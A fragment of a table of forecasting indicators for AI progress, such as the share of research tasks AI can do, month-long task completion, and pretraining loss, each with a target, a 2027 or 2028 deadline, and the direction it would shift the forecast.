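| Share of pre-AI research tasks that AI can do at a leading developer, judged by an outside assessor | 85% | 31 December 2027 | Up if reached; down if below 75% |
| New, unpublished month-long tasks, timed on people | One model completes half | 31 December 2027 | Up if reached; down if not |
| AI-written designs for new evaluations, judged by METR's staff | A quarter are useful | 31 December 2027 | Up if reached; slightly down if not |
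| OpenAI's pretraining loss on the same text | Falls by 0.10 in 12 months | 30 June 2028 | Slightly up if reached; slightly down if not |
| METR's six optimisation records that don't depend on proofs | Three improve at twice their old rate | 31 December 2027 | Up if reached; slightly down if not |
| Share prices of AI companies | Rise or fall by half | 31 December 2027 | Almost none in either direction |
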